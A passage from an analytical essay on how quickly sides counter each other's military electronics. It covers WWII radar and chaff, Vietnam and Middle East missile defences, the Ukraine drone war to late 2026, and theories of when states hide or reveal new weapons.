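
The RAF lost 11 of its 746 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 54.

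Losses rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% in three more raids on Hamburg over the next ten days. The German controllers could no longer pick out single bombers, but the cloud of echoes showed them where the bomber stream was. They began to broadcast a running commentary on its position, and twin-engined fighters joined the stream and hunted along it, a method the Germans called Zahme Sau ("Tame Boar"). On 17 August 1943, less than four weeks after Hamburg, it helped them destroy 7% of the bombers that attacked the missile station at Peenemünde.

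Germany also copied Window quickly, dropping its own strips in October, about eleven weeks after Hamburg. Britain had delayed using Window to guard against this, but the danger had shrunk since 1940. Germany had few bombers left to send, and British night fighters often found them anyway, so the strips did much less harm than people had feared.

The British next tried to disrupt the running commentary. From October 1943, some Lancaster bombers carried a German-speaking crewman who listened for the controllers and jammed as many as three frequencies. Other German speakers in England broadcast false orders to the fighters. German controllers fell back on music from an armed forces radio station to signal cities to the fighters, with waltzes for Munich and jazz for Berlin, and the British jammed that as well.

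In late 1943 Germany introduced a new fighter radar, SN-2. It used waves about 3.3 metres long, so Window strips were far too short to affect it. Its large antennas slowed a fighter by up to 50 kilometres an hour, but by early 1944 most German night fighters had it. British losses over Germany averaged 4.1% in November, 4.4% in December and 6.3% in January. On 30 March 1944, the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, or almost 12%, which was Bomber Command's heaviest loss of aircraft in any raid of the war.

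### One captured radar, two German responses

In early 1943 Germany captured a British H2S radar, which bombers carried to map the ground beneath them, and went on to both counter and copy it. The radar's key part was the cavity magnetron, a hand-sized device that produced powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long. Such short waves gave a sharper picture from a small antenna, and German research on them had barely begun.

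The RAF first used H2S in a raid on 30 January 1943. On 2 February a bomber carrying it crashed near Rotterdam, and the Germans recovered the set.

German engineers countered H2S by building Naxos, a receiver that detected the radar's signals. They began fitting it to night fighters in November 1943, about nine months after the crash. O'Dell gives it a range of up to 60 miles. Many British crews left H2S on throughout their flights, so the Germans could often follow a raid from early on.

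The German company Telefunken based a fighter radar, the FuG 240 Berlin, on the captured magnetron. The radar reached combat units in April 1945, 26 months after the crash, and only about 25 sets saw service before Germany surrendered.

Copying therefore took almost three times as long as countering. A receiver like Naxos only has to pick up a strong signal and indicate where it comes from. A radar must produce that signal, time the faint echoes and turn them into something a crew can use. Telefunken also needed a factory that could make magnetrons. Allied bombing delayed both projects. One raid destroyed the first captured magnetron, but the Germans recovered another from a bomber shot down in the same raid.

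The comparison is slightly unfair because Berlin was a radar for finding aircraft, so Telefunken had to do more than reproduce H2S. The German government may also have put less effort into Berlin than into Naxos. But even if the true ratio was two to one, only the countermeasure was ready for the worst months of the British campaign.

The British were already replacing H2S with a version that used three-centimetre waves, which Naxos could not detect. They began introducing it in November 1943, but many bombers still carried the older version.

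### How long each advantage lasted

The German SN-2 radar lost its advantage after an inexperienced crew got lost and landed their fighter in Suffolk on 13 July 1944. The fighter carried both SN-2 and Flensburg, a receiver that homed on Monica, the radar that warned British bombers of aircraft behind them. In a test, Flensburg detected Monica from up to 130 miles away. Monica had been guiding German fighters towards the bombers, so the RAF removed it from every bomber.

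The British also had strips long enough to affect SN-2. They had used them that June to imitate invasion fleets on German coastal radars, and were dropping them against night fighters within days of the landing in Suffolk.

The table lists the main devices and the first countermeasure that substantially affected each. Most of the dates come from O'Dell, and some mark the start of a gradual process.

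| Device | First main use | Countermeasure | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freya (German early-warning radar) | September 1939 | Mandrel jammer, December 1942 | 39 |
| Knickebein (German beams) | September 1940 | Jamming, ready beforehand | 0 |
| Würzburg (German tracking radar) | October 1940 | Window, July 1943 | 33 |
| X-Gerät (German beams) | November 1940 | Effective jamming, January 1941 | 2 |
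| Y-Gerät (German beam) | Early 1941 | Jamming from the first attempt | 0 |
| Lichtenstein (German fighter radar) | February 1942 | Window, July 1943 | 17 |
| Gee (British navigation) | March 1942 | Jamming, August 1942 | 5 |
| Oboe (British bombing beams) | December 1942 | Jamming, January 1944 | 13 |
| H2S (British mapping radar) | January 1943 | Naxos receiver, November 1943 | 9 |
| Window (British chaff) | July 1943 | Tame Boar tactics, August 1943 | Less than 1 |
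| SN-2 (German fighter radar) | Late 1943 | Longer Window, July 1944 | About 8 |

The median lag is about eight months. Equipment that attackers used over enemy territory lost much of its value within 13 months, and often much sooner. The four German defensive radars lasted between 8 and 39 months.

Jones explains part of this difference. During the Blitz, crashed German bombers gave him a steady supply of prisoners, documents and equipment. He had none of these when he began to study German defences, so he had to use agents, photographs, intercepted signals and the raid on Bruneval. Before 1942, Britain also had less reason to hurry because it had few heavy bombers to protect. It also held back Window after it knew the method worked.

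### Why the Allies gained overall

British loss rates swung back and forth until the spring of 1944, but the two sides did not end roughly where they started, even though each kept countering the other. Between August 1944 and January 1945, the RAF lost only 1.3% of its bombers on its main night raids. At that rate, a crew would have a 68% chance of surviving 30 raids.

Part of the reason is that the British often had their next move ready. Oboe, their most accurate bombing aid, guided a few fast aircraft with signals from stations in England. After shooting down one of these aircraft in January 1944, the Germans learned how Oboe worked and jammed it within a week, and the hit rate fell from 90% to less than 25%. But the British had expected this and immediately switched to new versions on different wavelengths. They kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, and the Germans went on jamming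 it for more than six months.

German engineers were capable, as the SN-2 radar and the Naxos radar detector showed, but Göring's ban on chaff research left them less time to prepare for the chaff dropped over Hamburg.

The British could also sustain heavier losses. Bomber Command lost 1,047 aircraft between November 1943 and March 1944, yet its available crews rose from 515 in January 1943 to 974 in March 1944. In the year from March 1943, Germany added only 67 night-fighter crews, for a total of 376. Without its reserves of crews and aircraft, Bomber Command might have had to stop before it found a way to counter SN-2.

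Good intelligence made the British countermeasures faster and more precise. Jones kept his staff small and had the same people gather and interpret information, so that someone studying a photograph could connect it with an agent's report. He says they found about 740 German radar stations in occupied Europe and missed no more than six. Jones was describing his own work, so his account deserves some caution, but his early warnings about Knickebein and Y-Gerät did lead to jammers that were ready on time.

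O'Dell goes further and argues that electronic warfare was the main cause of the collapse of Germany's night defences. His best evidence is 11 trials in June 1945, in which the RAF flew mock raids against an intact German radar network in Denmark, with its German operators. The operators could never tell a decoy raid from a real one. He also points out that German fighters could still destroy 8.7% of a force on a clear night in March 1945, when they could see the bombers without radar.

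These trials show that the jamming worked, but not that it mattered more than everything else. They took place in daylight, without fighters, and with operators who had already lost the war. From mid-1944, Germany also ran short of fuel and trained pilots and lost its radar stations in France and Belgium. These causes alone could have greatly reduced British losses. The jamming probably made a large difference, but this evidence doesn't show how large.

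### American aircraft and the SA-2

After the war, guided missiles made ground defences much more dangerous to high-flying aircraft. The Soviet SA-2 followed an aircraft by radar and received steering commands from the ground. HistoryNet dates its first success to October 1959, when a Chinese crew shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft. In July 1965, a North Vietnamese SA-2 destroyed an American F-4 fighter and damaged three others.

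Werrell (2005), in *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence published by the US Air Force's Air University, gives figures for how well the missile did after that:

| Period | SA-2s fired per American aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Almost 18 |
| 1966 | 35 |
| 1967 | 57 |
| 1968 | 107 |
| Spring to autumn 1972 | About 60 |
| December 1972 | About 71 |

American pilots first countered the SA-2 missile by dodging it. It was large and left a trail of smoke, so a pilot who saw it in time could dive towards it and then pull up more sharply than the missile could. In November 1965, four months after the first loss, the Air Force sent in "Wild Weasels", aircraft with receivers that located the missile radars so that other aircraft could attack them. In the spring of 1966 American crews began firing the Shrike, a missile that homed on the radar's signal.

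The North Vietnamese also adapted, by switching their radars on only briefly, or by switching one on to draw a Shrike and then off before it arrived. The proportion of Shrikes that hit their targets fell from 28% in 1966 to 18% in early 1967. In 1968 the Americans added a missile that recorded where the last signal had come from.

In January 1967 the US Air Force began fitting its fighters with jamming pods. In the first nine months of that year, it lost five aircraft in the most heavily defended area, while the Navy, which did not use the pods, lost about 20 there. The comparison is rough because the two services may have flown different numbers of missions against different targets. The pods also required pilots to fly in tight formations, which were easier for enemy fighters to attack.

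Over the whole war, missiles caused only 8% of American fixed-wing losses to enemy action, and 19% of those over North Vietnam. Guns caused most of the others. But pilots often flew low to avoid the missiles, which brought them within range of the guns. The Americans also had to use many aircraft to protect the ones that carried bombs. Between April and October 1972, only about a quarter of the Air Force's 9,315 sorties over the north directly attacked targets on the ground. An air defence can therefore greatly weaken an attack without shooting down many aircraft.

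The SA-2 did better in 1972 than in 1968. In December that year, the United States sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi and lost nine of them in the first three nights. Successive waves flew the same route and made the same turn after bombing, and the turn weakened their jamming. The North Vietnamese also guided some missiles with a gun-aiming radar that the Americans had not expected and could not jam.

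The Americans changed their tactics by the fourth night. They varied the bombers' timing, headings and altitudes and spread chaff over a much wider area. The chaff then covered 85% of the bombers when they released their bombs, up from 15%. The Americans lost six more B-52s over the remaining eight nights. By 29 December, North Vietnam had fired about 1,285 missiles and run out.

### Israel against Soviet missiles, 1973 and 1982

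By early 1970, Israel had learned to jam and destroy the SA-2 missiles in Egypt. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked with a newer Soviet missile, the SA-6. It travelled on a tracked vehicle, could hit low-flying aircraft, and used radar frequencies that Israel's jammers did not cover. Aircraft that flew low to avoid it often came within range of the ZSU-23-4, a radar-guided gun with four barrels.

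Israel lost 78 to 90 aircraft in the first week. Werrell cites a US Army study that attributes 81 of Israel's 109 losses in the war to ground defences. Missiles other than the small shoulder-fired SA-7 caused 40 of these losses and guns caused 31. SA-7s or a mixture of weapons caused the rest. Egypt and Syria had older missiles as well as the SA-6, and Werrell does not say how many of the 40 losses the SA-6 caused.

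These losses were serious for a small air force, but they came to just over 1% of sorties, compared with 4% in the 1967 war. The missiles did more harm by keeping Israeli aircraft away from where the army most needed them. Arab missile crews also had trouble telling friend from enemy and shot down 45 to 58 of their own side's aircraft, more than Israel lost to them.

Israel began to break the defences within days by improvising. Its pilots dropped chaff and flares, and dived at the SA-6 launchers from steep angles because the missile climbed slowly at first. On the Egyptian front, Israeli ground troops did much of the damage to the defences. They crossed the Suez Canal on 16 October and overran missile sites, which let the air force support them. By the ceasefire on 22 October, Egypt had lost about 40 of the 55 to 60 missile batteries it had in action.

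By 1982 Israel had prepared a much better answer. In 1981 Syria had moved 19 missile batteries, some armed with SA-6s, into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. On 9 June 1982, Israel flew drones towards them as decoys, and the Syrians switched on their radars. Israeli aircraft recorded the radars' positions and frequencies and quickly passed them to jammers and attacking aircraft. Israel also fired missiles that homed on the radars, shelled the batteries with artillery, and sent commandos to destroy a control centre. It destroyed 17 batteries that day and badly damaged the other two. Syria sent more batteries, and Israel destroyed 11 of them the next day.

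Over the whole campaign, Israel lost three to six aircraft, while Syria lost 80 to 90. Werrell sees this as evidence that missiles were already becoming less effective against aircraft before stealth aircraft entered combat. But the Syrians made Israel's attack easier by failing to dig in their batteries, placing their radars badly, and trying to hide the sites with smoke, which helped Israeli pilots find them.

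Other air forces did not automatically gain the same advantage. In December 1983, the US Navy sent 28 aircraft against Syrian positions in Lebanon, using tactics that had worked in Vietnam. Its pilots dropped flares to decoy heat-seeking missiles, but the Soviet Union had modified the missiles to resist flares, and the Syrians shot down two of the aircraft.

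## The drone war in Ukraine as a measured countermeasure race

In the air war over Europe, a new radio device typically lasted about eight months before the other side found a countermeasure that substantially affected it. People who study drones in Ukraine usually estimate weeks or a few months. These figures are hard to compare because an estimate of two weeks may refer to a change in a drone's software, while one of three months may refer to a new weapon that thousands of soldiers have learned to use.

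### From large drones to small ones

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies planned to rely on large reusable drones. Ukraine lost nearly all its Turkish-made Bayraktars within months, according to *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, a July 2026 article from the independent Russian news site Meduza. Russia largely stopped using its own equivalents. Ordinary air defences could already find and hit these aircraft, so neither side had to invent a countermeasure.

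Much smaller drones took their place. Commercial quadcopters hovered over the front and showed gunners where their shells were landing. First-person-view (FPV) drones carried explosives, and pilots wearing goggles that showed the drone's camera view flew them into their targets. Even a radar on a tower or rooftop can detect such small, low-flying drones only within a few kilometres, and an air-defence missile costs far more than the drone it destroys.

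Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

### Jamming and new frequencies

A drone pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. Early in the war, quadcopters used standard frequencies, so an enemy could jam them without searching for the right one. Within months, pilots of the Chinese-made Mavic had new software that let them change frequency.

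FPV drones went through the same process on a larger scale. In 2023 most of them used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that spreads its power evenly across that range has only about a nineteenth as much power at any one frequency as it would if it covered just the span between the two old bands. Armies therefore need many more jammers, and Molloy finds that they have too few and that coverage along the front is insufficient.

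Soldiers could also tune a receiver to the frequency of an enemy drone's analogue video signal, see what the pilot saw, and work out which target the drone was heading for. Makers responded with digital links that hop between frequencies in a pattern shared only by the drone and its pilot.

### Satellite-guided weapons

Jamming also made some expensive Western weapons ineffective. The Excalibur, an American artillery shell, uses GPS to steer towards set coordinates. GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are very faint at ground level, and a jammer near the target can easily drown them out.

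Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a US congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that about 70% of Excaliburs hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later. A drop that large raises the average number of shells needed per hit from 1.4 to about 17. That May, the Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments that showed a similar fall, to below 10%, but over a period of months rather than six weeks. It also reported that Ukraine had stopped using the shell in 2023.

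Other Western weapons had similar trouble. Bryan Pickens, a former American special forces soldier who fought alongside Ukrainians, told the journalist David Kirichenko that many Western-supplied loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) had proved ineffective. Kirichenko explains in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that their designers had not expected constant jamming. Ukrainian units can't easily update the software in an American shell, whereas they can update a quadcopter's in an afternoon.

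### Fibre-optic cable and onboard guidance

A fibre-optic drone avoids radio jamming by sending commands and video through a hair-thin glass cable that it unwinds behind it as it flies. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", reported that Russia was using such drones. Molloy writes that Ukrainians replicated them a week later.

One of her interviewees said his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, so the copying may not have been as fast as it seems. The problem then was the cable, which cost $1,000 for 500 metres, or $30,000 for a 15-kilometre flight. The drones became common only after fibre production expanded in 2024 and 2025. By January 2026 both sides were flying them 15 to 25 kilometres, and later reports put their range at 40 to 50 kilometres.

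A fibre-optic drone's spool of cable is heavy and leaves less room for explosives, and the cable can catch on trees. In the Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly slowly through vegetation, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Soldiers also began to rely more on nets, which stop a drone however its pilot controls it. Ukraine has built tunnels of wire and netting over supply roads.

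Another way to defeat jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot picks out a target, and the drone's software recognises it in the camera image and steers towards it. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last several hundred metres this way. This works well against a jammer on a tank or truck, which is strongest close to the vehicle and may have little effect further out. The pilot still has to find the target and fly the drone most of the way there.

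### Shaheds and interceptor drones

Russia's long-range Shahed drones, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, led to a separate contest over Ukraine's cities. To locate the drones, Ukrainian soldiers first fixed networked mobile phones to poles and trees to pick up the sound of their engines. They later replaced the phones with purpose-built sensors. Once a drone was detected, crews with truck-mounted guns tried to get into position along its route.

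As the raids grew, Ukraine turned to small interceptor drones, which cost $1,000 to $5,000 each. An instructor had proposed the idea around 2023 to soldiers who thought it impossible. In February 2024, a Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone for the first time. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and by early 2026 its forces were receiving 1,500 a day, a rate of about 550,000 a year. The interceptors depend on radar because a pilot searching a dark or foggy sky through a small camera will rarely find the target.

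A Shahed can carry a jammer to cut an interceptor off from its pilot. If the interceptor is 10 kilometres from the pilot's antenna and 100 metres from the Shahed, a jammer with the same power as the pilot's transmitter will produce a signal at the interceptor 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's. The jamming gets worse as the interceptor closes in, so the interceptor also needs onboard guidance for the final approach.

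Ukraine stopped 92% of Shahed-type drones in May 2026, but at that rate 40 drones in a raid of 500 would still get through. Russia responded to the interceptors mainly by fitting Shaheds with jet engines to make them faster. Meduza says these engines cost about ten times as much as the old piston engines. *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that the new drones can reach 600 kilometres an hour, more than three times the old speed. Beskrestnov counted 1,500 launches of jet-powered Shaheds in July 2026 and 2,500 in August, with a couple of days of August left.

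A manager at the Ukrainian company Grim Tech said that Russia was attacking Kyiv almost entirely with jet-powered drones because interceptors had been stopping about 90% of the older ones (Adamowski, 2026, *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*). He was selling interceptors at a Polish arms fair at the time, so he had an interest in making them look effective. Still, Russia would have had little reason to pay for jet engines if the interceptors had not been working.

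By late July, companies were racing to build faster interceptors, according to *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones* (Bryan-Low, 2026), a report from the Farnborough air show. One Ukrainian firm planned a version that would fly at about 450 kilometres an hour. An interceptor at that speed cannot catch a 600-kilometre-an-hour drone from behind, so it has to approach from the front or side, which requires earlier warning.

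On 19 September President Zelensky announced that a new interceptor had worked against the jet-powered drones, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's New Interceptor Drone Successfully Used Against russian Jet-Powered Shaheds*. Three days later, Katola (2026) wrote in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the faster drones could leave a gun crew as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute. Tripling the speed would only cut that time to 20 seconds, so in the worst cases crews must also be spotting the drones later.

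### The domes over Kyiv

Russia also began to steer some Shaheds by radio from its own territory, which let an operator search for targets. These drones use a mesh network, in which each drone can relay signals to others. If jamming breaks one link, the signal takes another route, so a few jammers around important buildings are not enough.

Ukraine therefore tried to jam the network over all of Kyiv, with antennas and equipment at hundreds of sites. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Zelensky, said that the plan had been to finish this work in a few weeks and that it had forced Russia to pause and modify its drones (Safronov, *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, 2 November 2026).

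A month later Russia was still hitting Kyiv. Beskrestnov said on 2 December that one "dome" of jamming now blocked satellite navigation over the city and another blocked radio control. Russia was therefore relying on the drones' autonomous guidance, he said, and bombarding the capital "practically 'at random'". Attacks that day killed at least nine people and damaged the German embassy, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. If he is right, the jamming has probably made it harder for Russia to hit a chosen power station, but it can do little to protect people from drones that come down anywhere in a large city.

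### How long the cycle takes

The most quoted estimates date from the summer of 2025. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that the two sides were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. Kirichenko put it at typically a few months, but sometimes a few weeks, for example when Russia experimented with frequencies. David Axe reports both estimates in another article for CEPA, from early 2026, but gives no method for either. They seem to be the judgments of people who follow the war closely, not averages of recorded cases.

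Molloy estimates that Ukraine's long-range drones undergo major modifications every four to six weeks, with smaller changes in between. A Ukrainian manufacturer at the Polish arms fair said that its research and development took weeks, while foreign firms might need years, though it had a commercial interest in saying so.

The episodes with usable dates show how much depends on what one counts:

| Move | Response | Time | What the time measures |
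|---|---|---|---|
| Russian fibre-optic drones, March 2024 | Ukrainian copy | About 1 week | Making a device that Ukrainians had already built once |
| Ukraine's first use of Excalibur | Russian jamming | 6 weeks, or several months | The fall in the shell's accuracy |
| Russian attacks in fog, October 2025 | Thermal cameras on many Ukrainian drones | About 2 months | The spread of an existing device |
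| Jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers, by July 2026 | A new interceptor's first successes, September 2026 | At least 2 months | A new device, before mass production |
| Radio-controlled Shaheds, by September 2025 | Jamming across Kyiv, by November 2026 | About 14 months | Protection for a whole city |

Ukraine's response to Russian attacks in fog is the best example of one that spread along the front. Most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras, so Russian armoured vehicles could advance unseen in fog, and in early November they broke into Pokrovsk. Ukraine then switched a significant share of its small drones to thermal cameras, which detect heat. Axe notes that Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and had fallen to about 10 by the end of the year. The cameras may not fully explain the decline, since Russia also suffered 35,000 casualties in December.

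Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and the start date of the last one is only the date of a photograph of a radio-controlled Shahed. But they suggest the shortest estimates mostly describe software changes and first copies, whereas the eight-month figure for the Second World War refers to countermeasures that had a substantial effect. By that standard, Ukraine's cycle still looks faster, probably by a factor of two to four rather than ten or more.

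### What makes it fast and what stays slow

Small drones use parts from a huge civilian market, so an engineer who wants a different camera or antenna can usually buy one. A failed experiment destroys a cheap drone rather than a test aircraft. Kirichenko attributes staying ahead mainly to very close communication between developers and front-line soldiers, who can tell the maker within days that a drone loses its signal near a certain village. The maker also doesn't have to guess what jammers the enemy will use, because the enemy is already using them. A peacetime army, with no enemy jamming its drones, would find it hard to match this speed, however much it reformed its purchasing rules.

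It takes much longer to mass-produce a successful change and train people to use it. Every drone needs at least one operator, and an FPV team may also need a driver, a technician, someone to prepare the explosives and a second crew to fly a relay drone. Each side hunts the other's operators. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubikon, appears to have lost quality as it expanded, partly because Ukraine had been killing its operators since at least August 2025.

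Both countries also depend on China. Molloy finds an almost total dependence on Chinese suppliers for some components, including magnets, motors and processors, although some Ukrainian manufacturers now get at least 80% of their parts elsewhere. Both sides have also bought their fibre-optic spools from China. An engineer can redesign a drone around a different radio in weeks, but replacing a foreign magnet supplier requires new factories.

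### The Starlink block

Russia was hurt in 2026 by its reliance on a single foreign supplier. Its forces were using Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, for communications and to control some drones. In December 2025 Rubikon published footage of strikes that it said were 60 to more than 200 kilometres behind the front. The drones used included a type with a Starlink terminal. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian users in Ukraine without warning.

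The block disrupted Russian command and forced drone crews to use larger, more conspicuous antennas, which Ukrainians could find and strike. It came during a Ukrainian counterattack. In *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calls the block a strong catalyst for what followed but not the main cause. Ukraine had been preparing for months and had attacked by 29 January, three days before the block. The Russian government had also weakened its own army's communications by slowing the messaging app Telegram.

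Ukraine faces the same risk. Russian military bloggers say that the Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukraine used heavily in the spring of 2026, also connects through Starlink. Ukrainian forces keep alternatives to Starlink, including mobile-phone networks, fibre-optic links and couriers, but most would be little help to a drone 100 kilometres behind Russian lines.

### Whether either side has gained a lasting advantage

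The advantage has changed hands several times. Ukraine led in small drones early in the war. During 2025 Russia narrowed the gap by moving its artillery and headquarters further back, protecting them with jammers, and attacking Ukrainian supply routes.

By May 2026 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukraine had regained an overall drone advantage. Russia advanced by an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of the year, down from 9.8 in the same months of 2025, and in April it lost more ground than it gained. A Ukrainian official said Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. Ukrainian drones were hitting trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. In March, Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind earlier Russian positions, which drones would have made impossible a year before.

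The Institute does not expect this advantage to last, because it thinks Russia will very likely develop countermeasures. It cites a Russian blogger who doubted that Russia could adapt to the Hornet within six to twelve months. The Institute also urges Ukraine's partners to send more help while the opportunity lasts, so it has some reason to stress both the advantage and its short life. But the change in territory is large enough that the advantage is probably real.

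Meduza, writing about two months later with a different emphasis, argues that neither army has found a way to stop the other's drones, and that wars with masses of drones end in stalemate. Drones can spot and strike any large group of soldiers in the open, so neither side can gather enough soldiers to break through. Drones also carry too little explosive to kill people in good fortifications, so neither side can clear the way by wiping out the other's drone crews.

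These accounts conflict only in part, because they address different questions. The Institute mostly compares the quality of each side's drones and how well each side uses them, while Meduza asks whether anyone has an adequate defence. Ukraine can have the advantage in drones even if nobody has an adequate defence against them. The two accounts do disagree about the future, since the Institute calls the war "far from stalemated", though it accepts that neither side can yet turn a local success into a deep advance. By that test, Ukraine's advantage in the spring was real but not decisive, and by August Russia had thousands of jets that Ukraine was struggling to shoot down.

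Countermeasures have also made drones more expensive, an effect that may last longer. A jet engine, a spool of fibre or a better navigation system can help a drone get past jamming or interceptors, but each adds to the cost. Meduza points out that a drone with enough of these additions is a cruise missile, and only a few countries can afford those in large numbers. Drones may therefore lose some of their appeal to poorer armies even if no one finds a reliable way to stop them.

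### American superiority and the war with Iran

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026) that drones and AI are eroding American military superiority. He draws on the 39-day war with Iran that stopped on 8 April. The United States controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz.

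Scharre argues that the United States led for decades in stealth and precision weapons, which rivals found hard to make, but cheap drones require no special technology. Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. American defences often work, but using them can mean firing a $4 million Patriot missile to destroy a $35,000 Shahed. The United States used roughly half its Patriot missiles in the war, and replacing them will take years.

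Like Horowitz, Scharre expects AI to spread quickly through commerce and thinks adopting a new tool well matters more than inventing it. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology, which suggests that differences in skill often mattered more than differences in equipment.

The Iran war supports part of this argument better than the rest. It showed that a much weaker state could use up expensive American defences. But by Scharre's own account, missiles, not drones, destroyed a $300 million radar aircraft and hit five refuelling tankers. Geography also helped Iran a lot in keeping the strait closed, and a government can survive a bombing campaign without good drones.

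His comparison with Ukraine also suggests that the American disadvantage in drones is partly a choice. The US economy is about 140 times the size of Ukraine's, and the Pentagon plans to buy 340,000 cheap drones by 2027, although an earlier programme, announced in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems, produced only hundreds. Interceptors cheaper than Patriots already exist, including Merops, which costs about $15,000. If the United States bought enough of them, an attacker could no longer count on exhausting the American supply of Patriots with Shaheds, although the United States would still need Patriots to stop Iran's ballistic missiles.

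## When to hide a new weapon and when to show it

Ukrainian engineers send a new drone to the front as soon as it works, because they are already at war. A state at peace has a harder choice, because a hidden weapon can't deter rivals who don't know it exists, but once they see it they can start work on a copy or a countermeasure. In 1942 Britain and Germany each kept chaff secret for fear that the other would copy it.

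The film *Dr. Strangelove* makes fun of the first mistake. In it, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has told no one about it. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that the real Soviet Union built Perimetr, a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, and similarly did not disclose it for some time.

### Green and Long's theory

Most weapons still work after a rival learns about them, but a capability that exploits a weakness the rival could fix may stop working once the rival understands it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. North Korea might not believe the United States if it only said it could do this, but proof could allow North Korea to find the weakness and repair it.

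Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states sometimes gain by disclosing such capabilities, which scholars had mostly assumed they would keep secret. They argue that a state is more likely to disclose a capability if it has another way to do the same job and so could do without this one. Disclosure is also more likely, in their account, if the rival would be slow to respond or might not manage to respond at all.

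| | Rival can fix the weakness quickly | Rival would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no other way to do the job | Hide it | Depends on how long, and how much the state would lose |
| The state has several ways to do the job | Depends on how much the state gains by showing it | Show it |

Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s, belongs in the top left box. According to East German intelligence, it would have disrupted the Soviet Union's control of its forces, including its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, and the United States did not reveal the programme.

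The American response to the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 fits the bottom right box. The Reagan administration released radio recordings of Soviet air-defence crews, which showed that the Soviet government was lying about it. The recordings also revealed that the Americans could listen in. But the United States had other sources, and the Soviet air-defence forces would have found it expensive to change their procedures and codes.

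In the 2021 International Security podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long describes how the choice depends on circumstances. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make the rival back down, but the rival can then spend two years fixing the weakness that the capability exploits and start the dispute again. He thinks disclosure is most useful in long peacetime competition, where it can influence what the rival builds.

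### The evidence from submarines

Green and Long test the theory on American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States was good at finding them and had few other ways to get the same warning of a Soviet attack. It kept this ability secret because it thought the Soviet Union could counter it fairly easily. The Walker spy ring gave the secret away anyway, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

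By the 1980s American officials were much more confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew why it needed them. Admirals began talking about their success in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb.

The timing fits the theory, but one country's policy on one capability is limited evidence. The Reagan administration was also more willing to confront the Soviet Union in general, which could explain some of the openness. Nor had the United States been completely silent before then. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines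 were targets. The Soviet Union could therefore have learned of American intentions from public statements long before the Americans boasted of their capability.

The Soviet reaction is also hard to interpret. After Walker's disclosures, the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them, but it might have done much the same without a spy. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that the Soviet navy had long preferred defence and that better missiles let it act on that preference.

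### The risk of spreading the technology

Green and Long's two conditions are mostly about countermeasures. Disclosing a weapon can also help the rival, and any other country that is watching, to copy it through the demonstration effect. David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed this risk in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long.

The risk of copying needs a separate estimate because a rival that is slow to counter a weapon may be quick to copy it. It might need twenty years to make its submarines quiet but only five to build better listening equipment that can find the leader's submarines. A disclosure meant for one rival also reaches other countries, some of which may have no submarines to protect but still want to find those of others.

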